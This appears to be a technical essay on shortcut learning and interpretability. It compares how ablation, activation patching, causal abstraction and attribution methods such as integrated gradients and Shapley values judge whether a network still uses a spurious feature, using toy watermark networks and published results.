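Networks often learn a shortcut first and the core feature later. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network trained on coloured digits that learned colour first, with the digit's shape becoming dominant later. Whether the shortcut then loses its influence depends largely on how often it is wrong in the training data.

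Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with strings of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. They varied λ, the share of training examples on which the two features agree. At λ = 0.5, the spurious feature is uninformative. A separate group of neurons came to specialise in each feature. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. But when λ was high, the neurons for the spurious feature kept their weights long afterwards, including those to the output. When λ was about 0.6, these weights instead shrank as the networks learned the core feature.

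The training objective helps explain the difference. Let γ_c and γ_s be the strengths with which the core and spurious features push the score, and let φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turn a score into a probability. The loss is

L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

because the features push the same way on a share λ of the examples and opposite ways on the rest. If γ_c is 5, the value of γ_s that minimises the loss is 1.11 at λ = 0.9, 0.20 at λ = 0.6 and zero at λ = 0.5. In the first case the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8% when the features agree and 98.0% when they disagree. Its labels no longer depend on the spurious feature, but its scores do, and further training on the same data has little reason to change this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that γ_s would go to zero if γ_c could grow without limit. By their own formula, though, the best γ_s levels off at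 half of log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 1.10 at λ = 0.9.

When the shortcut is almost always right, the network may never learn the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer network with d inputs. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (XOR), and a third input matches the label on all but a fraction q of the examples. If q shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, then after about as much training as XOR alone would need, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. The shortcut gets a head start and grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to further learning, so the XOR feature hardly grows.

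The theorem covers a limited period of training and does not rule out that the network learns XOR later. With a fixed q, the XOR feature could overtake the shortcut in simulations with 100 inputs, although the network never fully forgot the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR feature initially grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.40 when the shortcut fails on 10% of examples and 0.09 when it fails on 1%, so learning is more than four times slower in the 1% case.

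Changing the training data can reduce a network's reliance on a feature without removing the feature's representation. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced examples, and found that this worked mainly by reducing the weights from the spurious neurons relative to those from the core neurons. This moves the network towards Muted. The restoration account covers how easily such a network could return to its old behaviour.

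Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined which layers are responsible for shortcuts, using small photographs with a digit blended into one corner. In the skewed training set, the digit nearly always matched the picture's class. Training on this set raised ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3% on pictures where the digit was uninformative. They then trained versions in which some layers learned from the skewed pictures and others from pictures with random digits. About three quarters of the extra error disappeared when only the last layer learned from random digits, and almost no extra error appeared when only the last layer learned from the skewed pictures.

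The earlier layers made the digit available as a shortcut, but they also kept enough information about the object for a different last layer to do fairly well. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured errors, so their figures show where the shortcut harms accuracy, but a layer could pass on the digit's influence without adding to that harm.

Removing data can also change which feature a network learns. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses another model with an XOR feature and a simpler shortcut. After retraining without a small group of examples, the shortcut became negligible and the network learned a core feature that the original had lacked. Methods that instead adjust the original network to forget those examples can miss this solution.

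### The three networks and the limits of editing inputs

Setting W to 1 instead of 0 changes the output of Duplicate and Standby from 0 to 1, so under the output account both use the watermark and Muted does not. These classifications are sensible, and we can make them without deciding which neurons or directions represent the watermark. The test also works when the model's weights are secret.

Testing whether a network has dropped a feature in this sense requires edits that change only that feature. Pasting a watermark onto an image comes close to this, but rewriting text often changes other features too. *RATE* (2024) examines reward models, which score a language model's replies. It uses another language model to rewrite replies with, for example, the opposite sentiment. If the rewrites changed only sentiment, a second rewrite that reversed the change should restore the original distribution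 of scores. It did not, so the rewrites had evidently altered other things that affected the scores. Cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, change two features on purpose, so they show which has more influence but not whether the network ignores the weaker one.

Features that occur together cause a similar problem. In tests on a classifier of toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava removed interjections along with any other suspect patterns in the same comment, and BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 24.3 points. Removing the interjections alone had no significant effect. A reviewer checked 100 of their accepted edits, from this task and the sentence task, and found that six did not preserve the correct label.

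Even with perfect edits, a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. If the watermark affects the output for one picture in ten thousand, a test on a thousand random pictures has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Spurious Tool Use* describes an agent trained to search the web for factual questions, which came with a pair of answer tags, and to run code for mathematics questions. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web, a response that ordinary questions would not have revealed.

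The output account also leaves out how a network produces its answers. It can't distinguish Duplicate from Standby, or Muted from a network that never encoded the watermark. It can't detect influences that cancel inside the network either. Suppose neurons a and b both copy W, and the output is S + a − b. Adding the watermark never changes this output, so by this account the network does not use the watermark. But if an engineer deletes b, the output becomes S + W, and every watermarked picture gets a higher dog score.

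## The view that removing it inside the network makes no difference

On the removal account, a network uses a representation if changing it, while the input stays the same, changes the output. In the network whose output is S + a − b, the watermark affects the answer only after someone deletes b, and on this account that effect shows that the network uses the watermark. Most research on the inner workings of networks relies on some form of this idea. Geiger and colleagues compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain and infer its function from which abilities are impaired.

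The comparison is imperfect because the next layer still needs a number in place of the removed neuron's output, and the experimenter has to supply it.

### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation replaces a component's value with 0, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on another input, usually a random one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, observe that practice varies greatly and that researchers have not agreed on the best method. They propose using whichever constant keeps the network's error lowest. Zero is popular, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component.

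The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion about whether a network uses a feature. Suppose half the pictures carry the watermark, a neuron is 1 on those pictures and −1 on the others, and the next layer uses only the neuron's square. The square is always 1, so the watermark doesn't affect anything later. But the neuron's average is 0, so zero and mean ablation both set it to 0, which changes the square to 0 and may change the output. Resample ablation sets the neuron to 1 or −1, so the square stays 1 and the output stays the same.

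Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* defends resampling by analysing the claim that a component "doesn't matter". A sensible reading is that the component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, although the network may still need them to stay in their usual range. A stronger reading, that the network ignores the activations entirely, would mean that we could replace them with enormous numbers without effect, but doing so would wreck almost any real network. Resampling keeps the activations in their usual range and breaks only their link to the particular input. Zero and mean ablation break that link too, but they also remove all variation in the activations and may put the network in a state that no input would produce.

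Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where this matters in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter most and measured the model's margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also barely changed the margin.

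The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically strayed only 0.12 from their averages across questions. The model's answers evidently depended on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular question. The usual safeguard, a comparison with random neurons, did not reveal this. So the owner of the cat-and-dog classifier can't conclude that a neuron carries the watermark just because zeroing it lowers the dog score.

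Resampling can understate a neuron's effect. If half the pictures carry the mark, a random replacement picture will match the original on the mark half the time. For a neuron that copies W, the average effect will be half as large as it would be if the experimenter always took the value from a picture of the opposite kind.

### Activation patching with a matched pair

Activation patching avoids this dilution because the experimenter chooses the second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris". The experimenter saves a component's activation from the Louvre run, copies it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

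The usual measure is the logit difference:

D = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)

Suppose D is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one component into the Colosseum run lowers D to 1, its effect is 4 − 1 = 3, out of the 7 points that separate the two runs.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure because components contribute to it roughly by addition. Probabilities are more misleading. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only serious candidates, adding 2 to D raises the probability of "Rome" by 38 percentage points when it starts at 50%, but by less than one point when it starts at 99%. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the top answer changes. The logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the model may pull the two logits together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately.

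The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment tests. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where the model represents the language of the text. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" shows which components determine the kind of fact the model retrieves. For the watermark, the natural pair is the same photograph with and without the mark. Unlike random resampling, this controls for the animal, the lighting and everything else in the picture.

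### Total and direct effects

Intervening on one component may change the values of later components. The total effect includes those changes, while the direct effect is measured with later components held at their original values. In both cases, we subtract the output after the intervention from the output before it.

For neuron a in Standby, whose equations are a = W, b = W(1 − a) and output = a + b, the calculation on a marked picture is:

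| Run with W = 1 | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 and let b react | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect of a is 1 − 1 = 0 and its direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Neuron a supplies the whole output, but removing it leaves the output unchanged because b then supplies it instead. Language models sometimes do something similar, which researchers call self-repair.

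We can also isolate the effect through b by leaving a at 1 and giving b the value it would have had if a were 0. The output becomes 2, so this indirect effect is 1 − 2 = −1, which cancels the direct effect.

In Duplicate, neither neuron responds to the other, so a's total and direct effects are equal. Both are 0 because b alone keeps the output at 1. The total effect of a is the same in Duplicate and Standby, but the direct effect differs. The removal account needs to specify which effect it uses, because a in Standby is out of use if judged by its total effect but solely responsible for the output if judged by its direct effect.

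In larger networks, researchers measure direct effects with path patching, which passes a changed activation to one chosen later component and the original activation to the others. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with components A, B and C. A might influence C only through B, or it might influence C directly while B amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching detects a direct connection from A to C only in the second.

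### Noising and denoising

The direction of a patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda call the run that shows the behaviour under study "clean" and the other run "corrupted". Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

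In the three small networks, W = 1 in the clean run and W = 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the output after each patch.

| Network | Clean run | Noise a | Noise b | Noise both | Corrupted run | Restore a | Restore b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standby | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Muted | S | S | no b | no b | S | S | no b |

In Duplicate, noising a leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so damaging one copy has no effect. But restoring a in the unmarked run gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, which is the full output. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the same structure as an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough, so denoising finds both components but noising one at a time finds neither.

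The pattern reverses if the network needs both copies, as in output = max(0, a + b − 1). Noising either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, while restoring only one does nothing. An experimenter who only denoises would miss both neurons. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the two methods to recover both kinds of structure.

Even the combination can fail if the experimenter patches one component at a time. Standby's b is 0 on both runs, so copying its value from either run to the other changes nothing. Only the joint interventions show that b can affect the output. With a held at 0, the output stays at 1 if b can change in response, and falls to 0 if the experimenter also holds b at 0.

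### Why a null result is ambiguous

*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, gives a common reading that if a patch does not change the output, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". This is only half true in Duplicate. Copying a from the unmarked run into the marked one does not change the output, and b does encode the watermark, but a also encodes it and can produce the whole output by itself. A null result from ablating one component therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped using the feature, or even that the component is idle.

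The same thing can happen when components' contributions are added together. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that every single patch may reverse a network's decision while no single ablation does. For example, suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score, for a total of −1, and the network answers "yes" if the score is positive. Deleting one component raises the score to −0.5, so the answer is still "no". Replacing that component's contribution with a contribution of 1 copied from another input raises the score to 0.5, so the answer changes to "yes". Measuring the score instead of the answer would have revealed both components' contributions. This would not work for Duplicate, where deleting one copy leaves the score unchanged at 1.

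This problem also occurs in trained networks. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a measure of information. The paper's explanation is that training had spread the feature over many units, so no single one was necessary. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

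Yavuz measured this kind of redundancy directly in three small language models. The questions required two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had on a one-step question whose answer was the intermediate one ("France"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

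There were only 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. A researcher who found one of these subsets and stopped looking might have taken it for the only one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the neurons represent, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin in a typical case. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer in a general way.

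### Testing a stated algorithm

An ablation may show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. Geiger and colleagues say that ablation can determine whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Their framework, causal abstraction, tests the stronger claim that a component plays the role of a particular variable in a simpler algorithm.

The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds the first two to get T, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, T is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, T is 9 and the answer is 15. If we take T from the second calculation and put it into the first, the algorithm's answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

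Suppose we think a certain neuron represents T. We copy its activation from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis. An output of 11 would show that the neuron affects the output but doesn't play the role of T. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The operation is the same as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact result. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

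We can apply this to Duplicate with a very simple algorithm, in which a variable M copies the watermark and the output copies M. If we match M with neuron a alone, there are four combinations of an original picture and a source picture:

| Original W | Source W | Algorithm's output | Duplicate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy is 75%, but this overstates the match, because the two rows in which W is the same in both pictures do not test it. If we match M with a and b together, the accuracy is 100%. Standby gives the same two figures. In both networks, the pair plays the role of the watermark variable and a alone does not. This result is more informative than the null ablation of a, though it doesn't show whether b is an active copy or a reserve.

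Interchange interventions and zero ablation also have different effects on constant components. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a component has the same value on every input, exchanging its values can never affect the output. The 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment were nearly constant. An experimenter studying where a network represents information can ignore such components, but deleting them can still change the output, because it replaces a constant nonzero value with zero.

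Causal scrubbing extends the test to a hypothesis about the whole network. The experimenter states which parts compute which properties of the input and which parts do not matter. Working backwards from the output, the procedure replaces each important activation with the activation from a random input for which the relevant property has the same value. It replaces the unimportant activations with those from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well after these replacements as before.

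This test suits the claim that a classifier has stopped using a watermark. If the classifier relies only on the animal, exchanging activations between marked and unmarked dogs shouldn't hurt its performance, so a drop would count against the claim. But Redwood Research acknowledge that the method can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset. If every dog and no cat carried the mark, there would be no unmarked dogs to exchange activations with.

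In Redwood Research's own tests, fairly detailed hypotheses were only partly right. Redwood studied a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. The full hypothesis scored 72%, and two less specific versions scored 84% and 88%. Redwood also studied induction, in which a language model predicts that a word will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored 35%, and a more complicated one scored 86%.

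A high score is not conclusive either. If a hypothesis leaves out components that inhibit the behaviour, scrambling them can improve performance and hide the omission. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the method, later said he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model.

### Finding every carrier

Suppose the owner of the classifier has found every component that carries the watermark at a layer that nothing bypasses. Patching all of them with their values from the unmarked version of a picture must give the same output as running the network on the unmarked picture. Removing every carrier at once therefore has the same effect as editing the input, so the removal account and the output account lead to the same conclusion.

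The removal account must also consider smaller sets of carriers if it is to count S + a − b as using the watermark. On this version, a network has stopped using the feature only if no set of carriers changes the output when patched. Patching both neurons shows that Duplicate and Standby use the watermark, and patching a alone shows that S + a − b does, but no patch shows that Muted does. If no patch changed the output, that would establish more than editing the input can, because it would rule out even influences that currently cancel each other for the pictures tested.

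The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of carriers, however. Twelve carriers have 4,096 subsets, and 40 have more than a trillion. The Stanford AI Lab raises a related problem for causal abstraction, which is that an algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of a large network in an astronomical number of ways.

It is also hard to know whether the list of carriers is complete. For a watermark, the owner can compare runs with and without the mark and list every activation that differs. But in a real network this may be most of a layer, including neurons that represent how dog-like the animal looks and whose activations shifted because of the mark, so patching them all does not identify a representation of the watermark. For a feature such as the sentiment of a long review, there may be no clean matched pair to compare, and researchers have to find the representation with probes.

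*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how removing a probe's direction can fail to remove the feature. Suppose two neurons in a layer contain the same value, y, and a probe reads only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction sets that neuron to zero, but a new probe can still read y from the second. If later layers also use the second neuron, performance does not change, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y.

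Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, or whether a string so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. After Jiang removed one probe's direction, new probes were almost always as accurate as the original ones. In Mamba, a pretrained model, removing a single direction lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%. Removing directions repeatedly, until no linear probe beat guessing, eliminated nearly all of its performance. Across two pretrained models, this fuller removal reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size. These large losses are less surprising than they would be for a watermark, because the quantity removed was also the answer the networks had to give.

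Training a new probe after each ablation takes little compute, and a successful probe shows that some of the feature remains. However, a failed linear probe does not rule out a nonlinear copy. Patching along a direction can also mislead, because it can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

The methods that search for carriers can miss copies. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) discusses methods designed to reproduce a network's output with as few components as possible. If a network has several mechanisms that do the same job, these methods may keep only some of them. Applied to Duplicate, such a method could keep a and leave out b, because a alone reproduces the output. If an owner relied on that result and deleted a, the network would still respond to every watermark.

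## The view that its share of the output is zero

In Duplicate, deleting either copy of the watermark alone leaves the output at 1, even though the two copies together produce all of it. The credit account handles such cases by dividing the output among everything that contributed to it. On this account, a network has stopped using a feature when the feature's share is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) likewise describes attribution as assigning blame or credit for an output to the input features.

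Attribution gives an amount instead of a yes or no, and it doesn't require editing pictures. But it depends on a rule for dividing the credit, and the common rules give different results.

### Three rules for dividing credit

Let F be the network's score, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the things that share the credit, which may be pixels or neurons. The simplest rule scores each by its gradient,

∂F/∂xᵢ

which is how steeply the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show what can go wrong with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. This flattening is called saturation.

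Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of the features, and for images it is often a black picture. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

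The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the cost of a shared service among the players who use it. Let v(T) be the output when only the members of a set T are present. Player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum covers every set T that leaves out i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent recipe: add the players one at a time in a random order, and average the change that each one makes on arrival.

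Supporters justify the last two rules with axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to any input that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that have equal values and play the same role. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

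*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that a set of axioms can be so strict that only one method satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method that respects symmetry among those that follow a single path from the baseline to the input. If we also allow averages over several paths, the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms but can give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, whereas the Shapley value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

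The axioms are also of limited use to the classifier's owner, who needs to know that a feature with no credit is unused. The dummy axiom guarantees only the converse, that an unused feature gets no credit. Completeness implies what the owner needs only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature.

### Credit in the three networks

The table shows the credit of each neuron when W = 1, with a baseline in which both neurons are 0.

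| Network | Neuron | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value over ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Duplicate | b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Standby | a | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Standby | b | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Muted | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duplicate's output is min(1, a + b), and a + b is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect and both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients gives each neuron 1/2, because a + b equals 2α along the path from the baseline, so the slope is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. The Shapley value is also 1/2, because whichever neuron is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use almost the same network to show that gradients and single deletions can both miss important inputs.

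For Standby, the gradient and integrated gradients in the table treat a and b as separate inputs to the sum a + b. The gradient for b is 1, even though b is inactive, because raising b would raise the output by the same amount. Integrated gradients multiplies this slope by b's distance from the baseline. That distance is 0, so b's attribution is also 0.

The Shapley column instead holds each absent neuron at 0 and lets the present ones run normally. If *b* is added first, it switches on because *a* is absent, and the output rises to 1. When *a* is then added, *b* switches off and the output stays at 1. If *a* is added first, adding *b* changes nothing. On average, *b* gets half the credit for an output to which it contributed 0. If we freeze *b* at its normal value of 0, *a* gets all the credit, so the choice between direct and total effects matters here too.

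Redundancy can therefore make a measure understate or overstate a neuron's use. Gradients give neither neuron in Duplicate any credit, although together they determine the output. Shapley values over ablations give Standby's idle reserve neuron the same importance as its active one, which makes Standby look identical to Duplicate.

The account works better when applied to the input. If the baseline is the same picture without the watermark, completeness ensures that the scores of the watermark's pixels add up to the effect of adding it. This total is 1 in Duplicate and Standby and 0 in Muted, which matches the output account. In the network whose output is S + a − b, the watermark's total is also 0, but integrated gradients over the neurons assigns 1 to a and −1 to b, which shows that their contributions cancel.

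### The baseline is part of the claim

The scores of 1/2 in Duplicate depend on the baseline of zeros. Suppose half the pictures carry the watermark and we use the neurons' average activations, 0.5 each, as the baseline. The output at that baseline is min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and it stays at 1 as the activations rise to their values on a marked picture. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value then both give each neuron a score of 0, although the watermark determines every output of this network.

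Baselines for images cause similar problems. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that pixels that match the baseline cannot get any credit. In *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) show that a black baseline makes dark parts of an object look unimportant, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is small there. Blurred and noisy baselines introduced other distortions. Choi and colleagues propose computing a separate baseline for each image, but say the general problem "remains largely unsolved".

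A reference input is easier to choose when the question is specific. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" An owner who wants to know about a watermark should use an unmarked copy of the same picture. But the total credit is then the difference between the two pictures' scores, which the owner could have found without attribution.

Another approach replaces absent features with what the data would lead one to expect. In this conditional version of the Shapley value, v(T) is the network's average output over pictures that match the present one on the features in T. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it can give credit to a feature that the model never refers to. Muted is an example. On the 80/20 pictures, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, its average output is 0.5 overall and 0.8 on marked pictures, because 80% of those show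 dogs. For a marked dog, the watermark therefore earns

½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15

out of a total of 0.5, and the shape earns the other 0.35. On balanced pictures, the average output is 0.5 with or without the mark, so the watermark's credit is 0. An owner who scored the old classifier on the old pictures and the retrained one on balanced pictures could see the credit vanish even if retraining had changed nothing.

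This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten variables, and the conditional version still gave credit to all seven of the others. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a variable it should not.

The opposite error can also occur, even with a sensible baseline: a feature that matters gets zero credit. Suppose the dog score depends on the watermark's opacity o as 4o(1 − o). With no mark as the baseline, a mark at full opacity gets F(1) − F(0) = 0 under both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, yet a half-transparent mark would raise the score by 1. The gradient at full opacity is −4, so it reflects the score's dependence on opacity where the other two rules give zero, the reverse of what happened in Duplicate.

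Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. They consider whether the scores from any method that satisfies completeness and linearity can show that the output responds to changes in a feature near the present input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no way of interpreting the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than random guessing. The gradient is reliable only for very small changes.

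Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight datasets to test how often the scores mislead in practice, which a worst-case theorem does not show. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients did better on some simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test involved scoring single pixels, which is harder than detecting a watermark that covers many pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output, which is the output account's test.

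A non-zero share can also be hard to interpret. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. Leaving out any feature makes the expected output 0, so all of them get equal shares. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 1/2. But adding 0.1 to the second would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1%.

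### Training a network to reduce a feature's credit

Because attribution scores are cheap to compute, developers can also use them in training. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, describe a method from 2017, "right for the right reasons", for which someone marks the irrelevant part of each training picture. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, it minimises

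L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss and m is a mask that is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. The second term penalises any gradient inside the mask, and λ sets its strength.

Saturation weakens this penalty. Duplicate's output is min(1, 2w), where w is the strength of the watermark, from 0 to 1. At full strength the gradient is 0, so a marked picture incurs no penalty even though the mark determines the output. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient they can find when they vary the masked region. In Duplicate, this would reveal a slope of 2 once the search reached marks below half strength.

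They tested both penalties on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. Accuracy on the worst group was 51.7% without a penalty, 63.0% with the original one, and between 66.7% and 78.2% with three versions of their own. The original penalty also lowered average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the classifier trained with the original penalty had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch, so a low gradient on a spurious feature may only mean that all the gradients are low.

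Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply such penalties inside the network. They made a version of Waterbirds, the bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, in which the background always matched the type of bird, so the training labels gave no reason to prefer one to the other. From 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, they estimated the direction v in which the activations z change with the background. They then penalised the square of an attribution score along v, such as one of these:

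gradient: ∇s(z)·v

gradient × input: (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

where s is the score for a class. Across several such penalties, accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7% when the whole network was trainable and the penalty acted on its last layer.

When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed during training, the network began to represent the background in a different direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they recomputed v every 100 steps. The choice of score also affected what the network dropped. The first score is zero only if the class score stops responding to v. When they penalized this score, a probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. The second score is a product, so it is also zero when z·v is zero, and the earlier layers can make z·v zero by no longer encoding the background. When they penalized this score, the representations of land and water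 pictures of the same type of bird merged. The first result resembles Muted, while the second comes closer to satisfying the readout account.

### Reliance on a missing feature

All these penalties act on a feature that is present in the picture, but a network can also respond to a feature's absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron requires a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and another source of activation, such as a constant. For example, the neuron max(0, 1 − W) is 1 on unmarked pictures and 0 on marked ones.

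Such neurons are apparently common. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each channel near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and pasted small patches of other pictures into the corners. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, and patches chosen for suppressing the channel lowered it to 0.03. A large drop is unsurprising because they chose the patches for this effect, but it shows that suppression occurs. Suppression also has some influence on the classifier's predictions. When they allowed the patches to suppress neurons but not to excite them, suppressing patches changed 8.2% of correct predictions, compared with 3.5% for random ones.

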